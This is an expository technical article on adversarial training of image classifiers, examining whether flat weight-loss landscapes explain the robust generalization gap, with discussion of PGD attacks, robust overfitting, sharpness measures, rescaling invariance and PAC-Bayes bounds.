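# Does a flat weight-loss landscape predict robust generalization?

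## Adversarial training and the robust generalization gap

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that an attacker has changed within a small fixed bound so that a neural network misclassifies it. The change can be invisible to a person. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network that classified 99.2% of handwritten test digits correctly, but a simple one-step attack cut its accuracy to 6.4%. The paper also set out the form of adversarial training that most later work on defences builds on, in which the training procedure generates new attacked inputs at each step and the network learns from them.

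Adversarial training makes networks much more robust on training images than on new ones. One proposed explanation is the shape of the loss around the final weights. The network is at a sharp point if small changes to those weights raise the loss steeply, and at a flat point if they barely change it. Several research groups have argued that robustness carries over to new images better at flat points. Judging that claim requires knowing what adversarial training minimizes and how its failure on new data is measured.

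### A minimum over weights and a maximum over inputs

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training. The standard attack bound is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which measures the largest change to any single colour value. The attacker may therefore change every value in the image by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

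Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even at the worst input inside that bound. For n training images x with labels y, and a network f with weights w, the objective is

$$\min_{w}\ \rho(w),\qquad \rho(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here ℓ is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training. Mądry and colleagues called the value of the inner problem the adversarial loss. The weight-loss landscape is ρ(w) plotted against the weights.

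Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which despite its name climbs the loss. It starts at a random point within the bound and repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f_w(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each colour value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the gradient's size, so every value moves by the same amount α, and the projection Π returns any value outside the bound to its edge. With α = 2/255 and no random start, a colour value of 100 that keeps increasing reaches 108 after four steps. The fifth would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. Training then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, updates the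 weights, and attacks the next batch using the new weights.

Danskin's theorem justifies using the gradient at the worst input as the gradient of the whole objective. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks are not smooth and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss on training data still fell steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst input a gradient method can find, though it may miss worse inputs.

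### Adversarial loss and robust error

Researchers report both robust error and adversarial loss. Robust error is the share of attacked images that the network misclassifies, and robust accuracy is the remainder. Adversarial loss also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose the network gives an attacked image probability 0.4 for its correct class and 0.5 for a wrong one. The network misclassifies the image, and the loss is about 0.9. If the attack pushes the correct class's probability down to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6 but the robust error stays the same.

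Adversarial loss can therefore fall without a matching fall in robust error, as *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) showed on CIFAR-10. Late in training, the network's adversarial loss on test images reached about 4, well above the 2.3 expected from a uniform guess over ten classes. Most of that loss came from images the network already misclassified, and in that range a lower loss mostly meant less confident mistakes. Label smoothing, which trains on softened labels, and label noise, which randomly corrupts some labels, both reduced the loss. But smoothing lowered robust test error only from 62.8% to 61.2%, while noise lowered it to 56.2%. Below a loss of about 2.3, improvements in loss did carry over to robust error. The distinction matters because sharpness is a property of the loss, while users of the network care about the error.

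Measured robust accuracy also depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. For a stricter estimate, researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of three gradient-based attacks and one that only queries the network's outputs. In *Generalist++* (2025), an adversarially trained ResNet-18 scores 48.29% against PGD-20 and 44.37% against AutoAttack. Because AutoAttack stops as soon as it finds a misclassification and isn't designed to maximize cross-entropy, Stutz and colleagues used it to measure robust error but used PGD to measure adversarial loss.

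### The gap

The robust generalization gap is robust error on test data minus robust error on training data or, equivalently, training robust accuracy minus test robust accuracy. (Some authors use "robust generalization" for something else: in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) it means robustness to kinds of perturbation that were absent from training.)

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020) brought the flatness explanation to prominence in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, for 200 epochs, or passes through the data, using PGD-10 at the 8/255 bound. At the end, the network correctly classified about 84% of training images under attack and about 43% of test images, a gap of 41 points. They note that ordinary training on clean images leaves a gap of less than 10 points.

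### Robust overfitting

Earlier that year, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) had shown in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that much of this damage arises late in training. Their main CIFAR-10 run used a Wide ResNet, a larger network, and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error fell to a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while adversarial loss on the training data kept falling. They named this robust overfitting. Error on clean test images meanwhile fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the problem would not have been visible from clean accuracy alone.

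The effect appeared on several datasets. On CIFAR-100, robust error rose from a low of 71.9% to 78.6% at the end of training, and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it rose from 39.0% to 45.6%. Continuing to train a released ImageNet model at a bound of 4/255 raised its robust error from 62.7% to 85.5%, though with large swings between epochs. Smoother learning-rate schedules still led to overfitting in most cases, and their best checkpoints were worse. Wider networks reached lower robust error but also overfitted.

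The remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Much of the field's apparent progress turned out to come from when researchers stopped training. TRADES, then a leading method, trains on clean images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and the attacked version. Its reported robust error of 43.4% had looked like a clear advance on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to convergence, and its error rose to 50.6%. When they stopped plain adversarial training early, on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack, its error was 42.3%.

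Choosing the best epoch by test error could leak test data into the result, so "Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" also tested early stopping on a PreAct ResNet-18 using 1,000 held-out training images. This gave 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest test error. Other standard remedies did worse when trained to the end: 48.8% for cutout (masking part of each image), 49.1% for mixup (blending pairs of images) and 55.2% for a penalty on large weights. Only extra data combined with early stopping clearly beat early stopping alone, at 40.2%. Since then, a new method has had to outperform an early-stopped baseline for its gains to count for much.

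Wu and colleagues' PreAct ResNet-18 follows the same pattern. Its robust accuracy on test data peaks at epoch 103, when it is roughly 60% on training data and 53% on test data. By epoch 200, it is 84% on training data and 43% on test data. The gap grows from about 7 points to 41, with about 24 of the 34 added points coming from better robustness on the training images and only 10 from worse robustness on the test images. This split is approximate because the 53% comes from a 20-step attack and the other figures from a 10-step one. A widening gap therefore largely reflects how closely the network has fitted its training data.

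### Why a small gap can mean a weak model

By definition, robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the gap. A network that assigns every image to the same class has 10% robust accuracy on both the training and test sets of CIFAR-10, so it has no gap. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks collapsed into such constant predictions when trained against PGD.

The same arithmetic applies to realistic cases, though they are less extreme. Stutz and colleagues compared many variants of adversarial training on a ResNet-18. Besides TRADES, the table below includes MART, which puts more weight on images that the network tends to misclassify, and training with extra unlabeled images that an ordinary classifier labels first. Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that favours flat regions of the loss, and AutoAugment applies a stronger set of random image transformations. All figures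 are percentages or percentage points at the end of training, converted from robust error.

| Method | Robust accuracy, training | Gap | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 89.3 | 52.1 | 37.2 |
| MART | 79.2 | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Entropy-SGD | 53.9 | 12.5 | 41.4 |
| TRADES | 84.2 | 40.9 | 43.3 |
| AutoAugment | 52.1 | 6.1 | 46.0 |
| Extra unlabeled images | 56.8 | 5.7 | 51.1 |

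Entropy-SGD has a gap 28 points smaller than that of TRADES and a slightly lower test accuracy. Test accuracy was measured on only 1,000 images, so a two-point difference is close to sampling noise, and the two methods should be treated as equal on test data. The much smaller gap does not improve test accuracy because Entropy-SGD's training accuracy is lower by slightly more than 28 points. AutoAugment and extra unlabeled images have almost the same gap, but their test accuracies differ by 5 points, nearly all of it due to a difference in training accuracy.

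Wu and colleagues found the same with early stopping. It had the smallest gap of the methods they compared, but not the highest test robustness, because it stopped when training robustness was only 60%. A method can shrink the gap simply by fitting the training data less, so any claim that flatness "improves robust generalization" needs to be checked for whether test robustness improved or only the gap.

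### The gap in recent models

The 41-point gap was measured on a small network from 2020 that trained only on the original images. The strongest models since then have relied on generated data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, added up to 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. They report that the generated images eliminated robust overfitting. In their largest run, four fifths of every batch was synthetic, and each synthetic image was used fewer than two times on average over 2,000 epochs, so most of the training data was seldom repeated. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised robust accuracy to 74%.

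These results limit how large the gap can be. A network with 74% robust accuracy on test images can have a gap of at most 26 points, even if it resists every attack on its training images, and the actual gap is probably smaller. Some of the remaining test error may not be a failure to generalize. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human accuracy on such attacked images would also level off near 90%, because some of the images no longer match their original labels.

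*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports much smaller gaps of 1.72% for its own method on a ResNet-50 and 9.79% on ImageNet with a vision transformer. These figures are hard to compare with the 41 points because "robust gap" can mean the difference between training and test or between the best and last epoch. The arithmetic above also means that neither figure shows that a model is strong. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) still lists robust overfitting as a known weakness of adversarial training and calls synthetic data arguably the most effective remedy so far.

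### Flat minima in ordinary training

The idea that flatness might explain the gap came from networks trained on clean images. Intuitively, the loss surface for test data resembles the one for training data but doesn't match it exactly, so the loss should rise less from training to test data when the weights lie in a wide, flat region. Stutz and colleagues credit Keskar and colleagues (2017) and Jiang and colleagues (2020) with the main evidence. Keskar's group linked the better generalization of networks trained with small batches to flatter minima, measuring flatness by how much the loss rises under the worst small change to the weights. Jiang's group found in a large empirical comparison that such worst-case measures were among the useful predictors of generalization. However, Dinh and colleagues (2017) pointed out that rescaling a network's weights can give it almost any flatness value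 under at least some of the measures then in use, without changing its predictions.

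## How sharpness of the adversarial loss is measured

To measure sharpness for the ordinary loss, a researcher changes the weights by a specified amount, runs the same images through the network again and records how much the loss rises. For the adversarial loss, the researcher also has to rerun the attack after every change, because the worst inputs for one set of weights are generally not the worst for another. The result depends on the direction and size of the change, and on whether that size is absolute or relative to the weights. Some of the disagreement about flatness and robustness comes from these choices.

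### Plotting the loss along a random direction

The most common picture of sharpness is a plot of the loss along a straight line through the final weights. The researcher picks a direction d, which holds one number for every weight, and computes the adversarial loss at a series of points along it:

$$g(\alpha)=\rho(w+\alpha d)$$

In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues drew the numbers in d from a Gaussian distribution. A raw random direction does not allow a fair comparison between networks, since the same step can be large for a network with small weights and negligible for one with large weights. They therefore used filter normalization, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018 for the ordinary loss. A filter is the group of weights that computes one output channel of a convolutional layer. For filter j in layer l, the normalization is

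$$d_{l,j}\leftarrow\frac{d_{l,j}}{\|d_{l,j}\|}\,\|w_{l,j}\|$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. A filter of norm 2 gets a direction of norm 2, and a filter of norm 0.1 gets a direction of norm 0.1. With α = 0.1, every filter then moves by 10% of its own size.

For each value of α, PGD attacks the training images using the network with the perturbed weights, and g(α) is the mean cross-entropy on the resulting images. A curve that stays low on both sides of α = 0 indicates a flat point, and one that rises steeply indicates a sharp point.

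Wu and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten random directions and got curves of nearly the same shape for the same checkpoint. They also made some two-dimensional plots, using two random directions at once, and again found a flatter landscape at epoch 100 than at epoch 200. Each of these plots took about four days on one graphics card, compared with about two hours for a one-dimensional plot. These checks show that the plot is repeatable for random directions, but they don't show how the loss changes in the few directions where it rises fastest, because a random direction almost never follows them.

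### Fresh and reused adversarial examples

Two earlier studies examined weight-space plots of robust networks and found no sign that flatness helps. According to Wu and colleagues, both studies made the mistake of generating adversarial examples only for the original network and reusing them at every point of the plot.

Reuse makes the loss too low everywhere except at the centre. Let x′₀ be the worst input for the original weights w. After the weights move, x′₀ is still within the attack bound, but some other input may now be worse:

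$$\ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x'_0),y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+\alpha d}(x'),y\big)$$

At α = 0, reused adversarial examples give the same loss as recomputed ones. At other values of α, they give the same loss or a lower one, so the valley looks flatter than it is. For example, suppose a classifier scores the correct class by multiplying one input value by a weight of 0.1. The attacker lowers the input to reduce the score. If perturbing the weight changes it to −0.1, lowering the input raises the score, so the old attack helps the classifier and the attacker should raise the input instead. The size of the error can differ between networks, so reused examples may rank two networks' sharpness in the wrong order.

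In one of the two studies, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries* (2019), Prabhu, Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-32 on clean CIFAR-10 images, generated one adversarial example for each training image, and fine-tuned the network for 200 epochs on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They did this separately for a one-step attack, for PGD, and for an attack that shifts pixels instead of changing their values. Fine-tuning on PGD examples raised accuracy against PGD from 0% to 51.2%. The landscape looked smoothest for the network trained only on clean images and sharpest for the one fine-tuned on one-step attacks, although they had expected the fine-tuned networks to have flatter landscapes.

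Reused examples alone may not explain this result. They make a landscape look too flat, so they would produce the observed order only if they flattened the clean network's plot more than the others. The training also differed from adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues defined it, because the network saw the same adversarial examples in every epoch and could memorize them. Prabhu and colleagues warned that fine-tuning a clean network might lead to a different landscape from adversarial training from scratch.

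The other study, *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018), compared two ResNets with the same architecture and about 90% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, the network with ordinary training had 0.0% accuracy and the one with adversarial training had 44.71%. Both loss landscapes looked wide and flat in weight space, with no obvious difference. When the loss was plotted against changes to the input image, the robust network's landscape was clearly flatter. The study concluded that the weight-space landscape has no obvious relationship with robustness.

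Those weight-space plots probably didn't show adversarial loss. A network that misclassifies every attacked image would normally have a much higher adversarial loss than one that gets 45% of them right, so its surface should be visibly higher. Yu and colleagues also attribute the flat surfaces to the networks' high accuracy, an explanation that fits loss on clean images better. Either way, the plots don't show how adversarial loss responds to a change in weights. Neither study compared adversarially trained networks with different robust generalization gaps, although the flatness explanation is about differences between such networks.

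### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

A plot gives a shape and no number, so it can't say how much sharper one network is than another. Stutz and colleagues defined two numerical measures. Both limit the weight perturbation ν to a neighbourhood whose size depends on the weights themselves:

$$B_\xi(w)=\big\{\,w+\nu:\ \|\nu^{(l)}\|_2\le\xi\,\|w^{(l)}\|_2\ \text{ for every layer } l\,\big\}$$

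With ξ = 0.5, the perturbation in each layer can be up to half as large as that layer's weights. Biases count as separate layers. The parameters of batch normalization, which standardizes a layer's outputs, stay fixed.

Average-case sharpness is the mean rise in adversarial loss over random perturbations in this neighbourhood. If ρ is now the mean adversarial loss on test images, it is

$$S_{\mathrm{avg}}(w)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\rho(w+\nu)\big]-\rho(w)$$

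Worst-case sharpness replaces the mean with the maximum:

$$S_{\mathrm{worst}}(w)=\max_{w+\nu\,\in\,B_\xi(w)}\rho(w+\nu)\;-\;\rho(w)$$

Computing ρ includes running the attack, so the first term in both formulas uses adversarial examples made for the perturbed network. Subtracting ρ(w) leaves only the increase in adversarial loss caused by the perturbation. If a network's adversarial loss is 1.5 before perturbation and averages 1.9 after it, its average-case sharpness is 0.4. A network that goes from 3.0 to 3.4 has the same sharpness, although it is much less robust.

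For the average-case measure, the researchers took the first 1,000 test images in batches of 128. They sampled ten weight perturbations for each batch and ran 20-step PGD against each perturbed network. The worst-case measure also searches over the weights, starting from random values. Each of the search's 20 iterations moves both the images and the weights in the direction that raises the batch's loss, then projects both back into their bounds. The images in a batch share one weight perturbation, but each has its own input perturbation. The researchers ran this search ten times and kept the highest loss. Like PGD on images, the search may miss perturbations that produce a higher loss.

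These measurements use test images, whereas Wu and colleagues plotted the loss on training images. Sharpness measured on test images can describe a trained network, but nobody could use it to predict test performance from training data alone. When researchers compare it with the test loss, both quantities come from the same images, so anything peculiar to those images, including very confident mistakes, can affect both. Stutz and colleagues also measured average-case sharpness on 1,000 training images, and its relationship with test loss was still visible but weaker.

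### Why the perturbation sizes differ so much

The average-case measure uses random perturbations with ξ = 0.5. For the worst-case measure, the main text of Stutz and colleagues' paper gives ξ = 0.00075, while the supplement gives 0.003 for the full tables of results. Even 0.003 is more than 160 times smaller than the value for random perturbations.

A random step in weight space usually raises the loss much less than a worst-case step of the same size, because a network has millions of weights and its loss is steep in only a few directions. In N dimensions, a random step's component along any one direction is typically 1/√N of the step's length, or about 1/3,200 for a network with ten million weights. A random step of relative size 0.5 moves such a network by roughly 0.00016 in its steepest direction, and nearly all the rest of the step is in directions that have little effect on the loss.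 A worst-case step of the same size can move the full 0.5 in the steepest direction.

The same point follows from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest one, λ_max, belongs to the direction in which the loss curves upward fastest. Near a minimum, for a step of length r,

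$$\text{mean rise}\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\,\bar\lambda,\qquad \text{largest rise}\approx\frac{r^2}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}$$

where λ̄ is the mean of all the eigenvalues. Average-case sharpness thus reflects the mean curvature and worst-case sharpness the extreme. When most eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are very large, a random step has to be far longer to raise the loss by the same amount. These formulas are only approximations here. A relative perturbation of 0.5 is too large for second derivatives to describe well, and the final weights aren't at a minimum of the loss on test images.

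Wu and colleagues perturbed the weights of an adversarially trained PreAct ResNet-18 and found that a random perturbation clearly raised its loss only when it was about as large as the weights. A perturbation in a loss-increasing direction raised the loss much more at 0.005 times the size of the weights.

The size of the neighbourhood also has to suit the measure. Stutz and colleagues found that when the neighbourhood was too small, ordinary fluctuations during training hid the changes in sharpness. With a random perturbation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, average-case values fell to between 0 and 0.4, though the ordering of networks remained visible. When the worst-case neighbourhood was too large, losses became unreasonably high and networks were hard to compare. Worst-case values also vary between training runs. The plain adversarially trained network scored 6.49, and a retrained copy scored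 5.1. A difference of one or two between the scores of two methods, each trained once, is therefore weak evidence that either finds flatter points.

### Rescaling a network without changing it

The Hessian's top eigenvalue measures sharpness without a choice of perturbation size, but it is open to the rescaling objection that Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* against most notions of flatness. Their argument applies to networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but can make the loss landscape around the new weights far steeper.

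A network with two weights is enough to see this. Let f(x) = a·relu(b·x), and fit it to the single training point x = 1, y = 1 using half the squared error. For positive b, the loss is

$$L(a,b)=\tfrac12\,(ab-1)^2$$

Every pair of positive weights with ab = 1 fits the point perfectly. All such pairs also compute the same function, because a·relu(b·x) then equals relu(x) for every x. The Hessian at any of these points is

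$$H=\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1\\ 1 & a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The zero belongs to the direction in which one weight grows as the other shrinks and their product stays at 1. The top eigenvalue is 2 at a = b = 1, but 100.01 at a = 10, b = 0.1. By this measure, the second network is 50 times sharper, yet the two give identical predictions on every input, attacked or not. Larger values of a make the eigenvalue as large as one likes.

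An absolute perturbation has the same defect. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to ½(1.1 × 1.1 − 1)², or about 0.022, in the first network and to ½(10.1 × 0.2 − 1)², or about 0.52, in the second.

If both weights increase by 10%, they become 1.1 and 1.1 in the first network and 11 and 0.11 in the second. The product is 1.21 in both cases, so the loss is about 0.022 in both. The same holds for any relative changes s and t, because the product becomes (1 + s)(1 + t) in both networks. Both measures of Stutz and colleagues use relative bounds for this reason.

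They also ran the test on their adversarially trained ResNet-18. Batch normalization follows every convolutional layer and cancels any change of scale, so they could multiply the convolutional weights and biases by 2 or by 0.5 with almost no effect on the predictions. Robust test error was 62.8% for all three versions. The top eigenvalue was 1990 for the original, 505 with doubled weights and 7936 with halved weights. Both changes are close to the expected factor of 4. A step of fixed length is half as large relative to doubled weights, and the rise in loss depends on the square of that relative size.

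Worst-case sharpness was 6.48 for the original network and 6.49 and 6.50 for the rescaled copies. Average-case sharpness was 1.21 for the original, 1.27 with doubled weights and 1.36 with halved weights. The researchers attribute the remaining differences to random sampling. Measurement noise can therefore make two networks that behave alike differ by 0.15 in average-case sharpness.

The eigenvalues come from the loss on clean images, so they don't directly measure the adversarial landscape. Rescaling would cause the same problem for the adversarial loss, because it doesn't change the predictions on attacked images either. The top eigenvalue rose as the network overfitted during a single training run, but it did not follow robustness across networks.

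Relative bounds don't remove every effect of scale. The neighbourhood above depends on the norm of a whole layer, so multiplying only one filter by 10 would allow larger changes to all the layer's other filters, even though batch normalization would again keep the predictions the same. Filter normalization avoids this problem because it treats each filter separately.

A scale-invariant measure also doesn't show that sharp networks generalize badly. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) repeats the rescaling objection to simple Hessian measures and reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalize perfectly. A relative bound prevents rescaling from producing meaningless sharpness values, but whether the remaining differences in sharpness predict robust test accuracy must be tested empirically.

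### Where plots and measures disagree

Stutz and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss of several networks along random and adversarial weight directions, computing new adversarial examples at each of 51 steps. They plotted the mean loss over ten random directions and the highest loss over ten adversarial ones. The table compares five of these networks, including ones trained with Entropy-SGD, the optimizer that favours flat regions; Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight; and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which moves the weights in a loss-increasing direction before each training update. The third column describes how the loss looks along random directions, compared with plain adversarial training.

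| Training | Robust test error (%) | Appearance | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Top eigenvalue, clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, batch size 128 | 62.8 | – | 1.21 | 6.48 | 1990 |
| Batch size 8 | 58.2 | less flat | 1.55 | 12.27 | 3132 |
| Adam | 57.5 | less flat | 0.56 | 0.90 | 540 |
| Entropy-SGD | 58.6 | flatter | 0.28 | 1.80 | 5773 |
| AWP | 54.3 | flatter | 0.35 | 2.68 | 1200 |

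The networks trained with Adam and with small batches both look less flat in the plot than the plain one, although both are more robust. For Adam the plot is misleading, since its sharpness is less than half that of plain training by both measures. The small-batch network is sharper than the plain one by every measure in the table, including the eigenvalue, but its robust error is 4.6 points lower, so a flatter network is not always more robust.

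With AWP, the loss looks flat along random directions and very sharp along adversarial ones, yet its measured worst-case sharpness is well below that of plain training. This conflict probably arises in large part because the measurements reach different distances from the trained weights. The adversarial plots extend to a relative perturbation of 0.025, at least eight times the bound used for the worst-case measure, and the loss can be flat close to the weights and steep further out.

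Entropy-SGD has the lowest average-case sharpness in the table but the highest top eigenvalue. The scale of its weights may explain part of this difference, because it affects the eigenvalue but not the other measures. The eigenvalue also describes a single direction on clean images, while average-case sharpness covers many directions on adversarial images.

Plots can be misleading because readers see a curve's height along with its steepness, whereas the numerical measures subtract the height. The scale of the horizontal axis also affects how flat a curve looks. When Stutz and colleagues switched from layer-wise to filter-wise normalization, the landscapes generally looked flatter, mainly because the steps were shorter. For the plain network, the full direction had an average length of about 21.5 with filter-wise normalization and 33.1 with layer-wise normalization. Plots of the same network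 in two papers can therefore look different, and comparing them means little unless both papers used the same normalization and range of steps.

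## Why a flat minimum might generalize better under attack

The informal argument for flatness treats the test loss surface as a shifted copy of the training surface. If the trained weights w lie at a minimum of the training loss and the test surface is shifted by a short vector s, the loss rises from training to test data by about

$$\tfrac12\,s^\top H s$$

where H is the Hessian at w. With a single weight and a shift of 0.1, the rise is 0.01 if the curvature is 2 and 0.5 if the curvature is 100. Under attack, both surfaces show adversarial loss, but the argument is the same.

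The argument for flat minima treats the test loss landscape as a shifted copy of the training loss landscape, which depends on several assumptions, none of which is certain to hold. A shifted copy is as deep as the original, so some weights near the trained ones would have to be as robust on the test images as the trained weights are on the training images. Weights that robust probably exist, since one could train the network on the test images, but they may not be nearby. The direction of the shift also matters, because a small random step in the weights barely raises the adversarial loss. A short shift can therefore explain a large gap between training and test adversarial loss only if it points in one of the few steep directions.

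The argument also holds only if the shift is equally long for flat and sharp networks. This condition fails for the two-weight network from the rescaling example, which has training loss ½(ab − 1)². Its curvature is 2 at a = b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. Suppose the correct output on test data is 1.1 instead of 1. The nearest test minimum is then about 0.07 away from the flat point but only 0.01 away from the sharp one. The greater curvature and the shorter shift cancel exactly, so both networks have a test loss of 0.005.

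### A bound with a sharpness term

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") replaces the unknown shift with random noise that the researcher chooses. It gives an upper limit on the average test error of a network whose weights are randomly perturbed. The limit holds with high probability over the choice of training images, and it doesn't require the two loss surfaces to have the same shape.

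Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, rearranged a standard bound of this kind so that a sharpness term appears in it. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, Wu and colleagues applied it to adversarial training. Let R(w) be the robust error on new images, R̂(w) the robust error on n training images, and u Gaussian noise added to the weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

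$$\mathbb{E}_u[R(w+u)]\ \le\ \hat R(w)\;+\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_u[\hat R(w+u)]-\hat R(w)\Big\}\;+\;4\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The bound holds for attacked images as well as clean ones because the worst-case error on each image is still either 0 or 1 and depends only on the weights and that image.

R̂(w) is the training robust error. The term in braces is the expected rise in that error when noise is added to the weights. This is a form of average-case sharpness, but it uses classification errors on training images, whereas Stutz and colleagues used cross-entropy on test images. The last term measures complexity. The prior, P, is a distribution over weights that the researcher fixes before seeing the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the distribution of noisy trained weights is from P.

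The bound both adds and subtracts the training error, so it cancels, leaving the training error of the noisy network plus the complexity term. A network with 16% robust training error that rises by 30 points under noise therefore gets the same bound as one with 40% error that rises by 6 points. Reducing the error after perturbation reduces the bound, and flatness is only one way to reduce that error.

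One NeurIPS reviewer of *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* worried that training could shrink the sharpness term just by raising the loss at the unperturbed weights. That wouldn't lower the training objective, because the method minimizes the sum of the two, and the rise in loss would cancel the drop in sharpness. All four reviewers complained that the submission had no theoretical support, so Wu and colleagues probably added the PAC-Bayes analysis afterwards.

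### Two apparent misprints

The formula that Wu and colleagues print puts the logarithm outside the factor 1/n:

$$4\sqrt{\frac1n\,\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}}$$

For 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is about 14.5, which makes the printed term more than 15 even when the divergence is zero. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound with a term this large gives no information about any network. With the logarithm inside the bracket, where Neyshabur and colleagues put it, the same term is 0.07. Wu and colleagues also put it there a few lines later, so the printed version looks like a slip.

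The other slip is in the divergence. Both papers use a prior centred on zero with the same variance σ² as the noise. The log of the ratio between the two densities at a point v is (‖v‖² − ‖v − w‖²)/2σ². For d weights, the average of ‖v‖² over the noisy weights is ‖w‖² + dσ², and the average of ‖v − w‖² is dσ², so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\|w\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Wu and colleagues set σ = α‖w‖, which gives 1/(2α²), but they print 1/(2α). At α = 0.01, the correct value is 5,000 and the printed one is 50.

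Either way, the complexity term becomes a constant for all networks of a given size, and Wu and colleagues conclude that expected sharpness bounds the robust generalization gap. Strictly, the bound is expected sharpness plus that constant. A smaller technical problem is that the prior should not depend on the training data, but it now does through the size of the trained weights. The usual fix is to choose a grid of priors in advance, which increases the bound only slightly.

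Making the noise proportional to the weights addresses an objection from Neyshabur and colleagues. They argued that sharpness can't control generalization alone, because rescaling the weights changes the sharpness, and that it has to be considered together with the size of the weights. In one experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images plus varying numbers of randomly labelled ones. All the networks fitted the correct labels perfectly, but test error grew with the number of random labels. Worst-case sharpness tracked test error poorly. Expected sharpness and the KL term together did better, because networks with higher test error had larger weights at the same sharpness. But even the combined measure couldn't explain why, in a different test on handwritten digits, networks with more than 128 hidden units kept generalizing well.

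### What the bound gives in numbers

Whether the bound guarantees anything depends on the size of the constant. Wu and colleagues don't evaluate it, and the figures that follow come from a calculation that isn't in their paper.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d weights has a total length of about σ√d. If that length is γ times the length of the weight vector, then σ = γ‖w‖/√d and

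$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{d}{2\gamma^2}$$

A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, and Wu and colleagues used γ = 0.005 for AWP in most of their experiments. With these values, the divergence is 2.24 × 10¹¹. Dividing it by 50,000 images gives 4.48 million, and four times the square root of that is about 8,466.

A better prior greatly lowers this figure. *Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) proves that the best variance for a prior centred on zero is σ² + ‖w‖²/d. The divergence then becomes (d/2) ln(1 + 1/γ²). The table gives the complexity term for both priors.

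| Noise length relative to weights (γ) | Prior with the same variance as the noise | Prior with the best variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 8,466 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 54 |
| 1 | 42 | 35 |

Even the best entry is 35 times the largest possible error rate. A standard form of the theorem has 1/√2 in place of the factor 4, which would divide every entry by about 5.7, but the best entry would still exceed the largest possible error rate. To bring the complexity term in the formula above down to 1, the noise vector would have to be about 42 times as long as the weight vector, and no trained network would work with that much noise.

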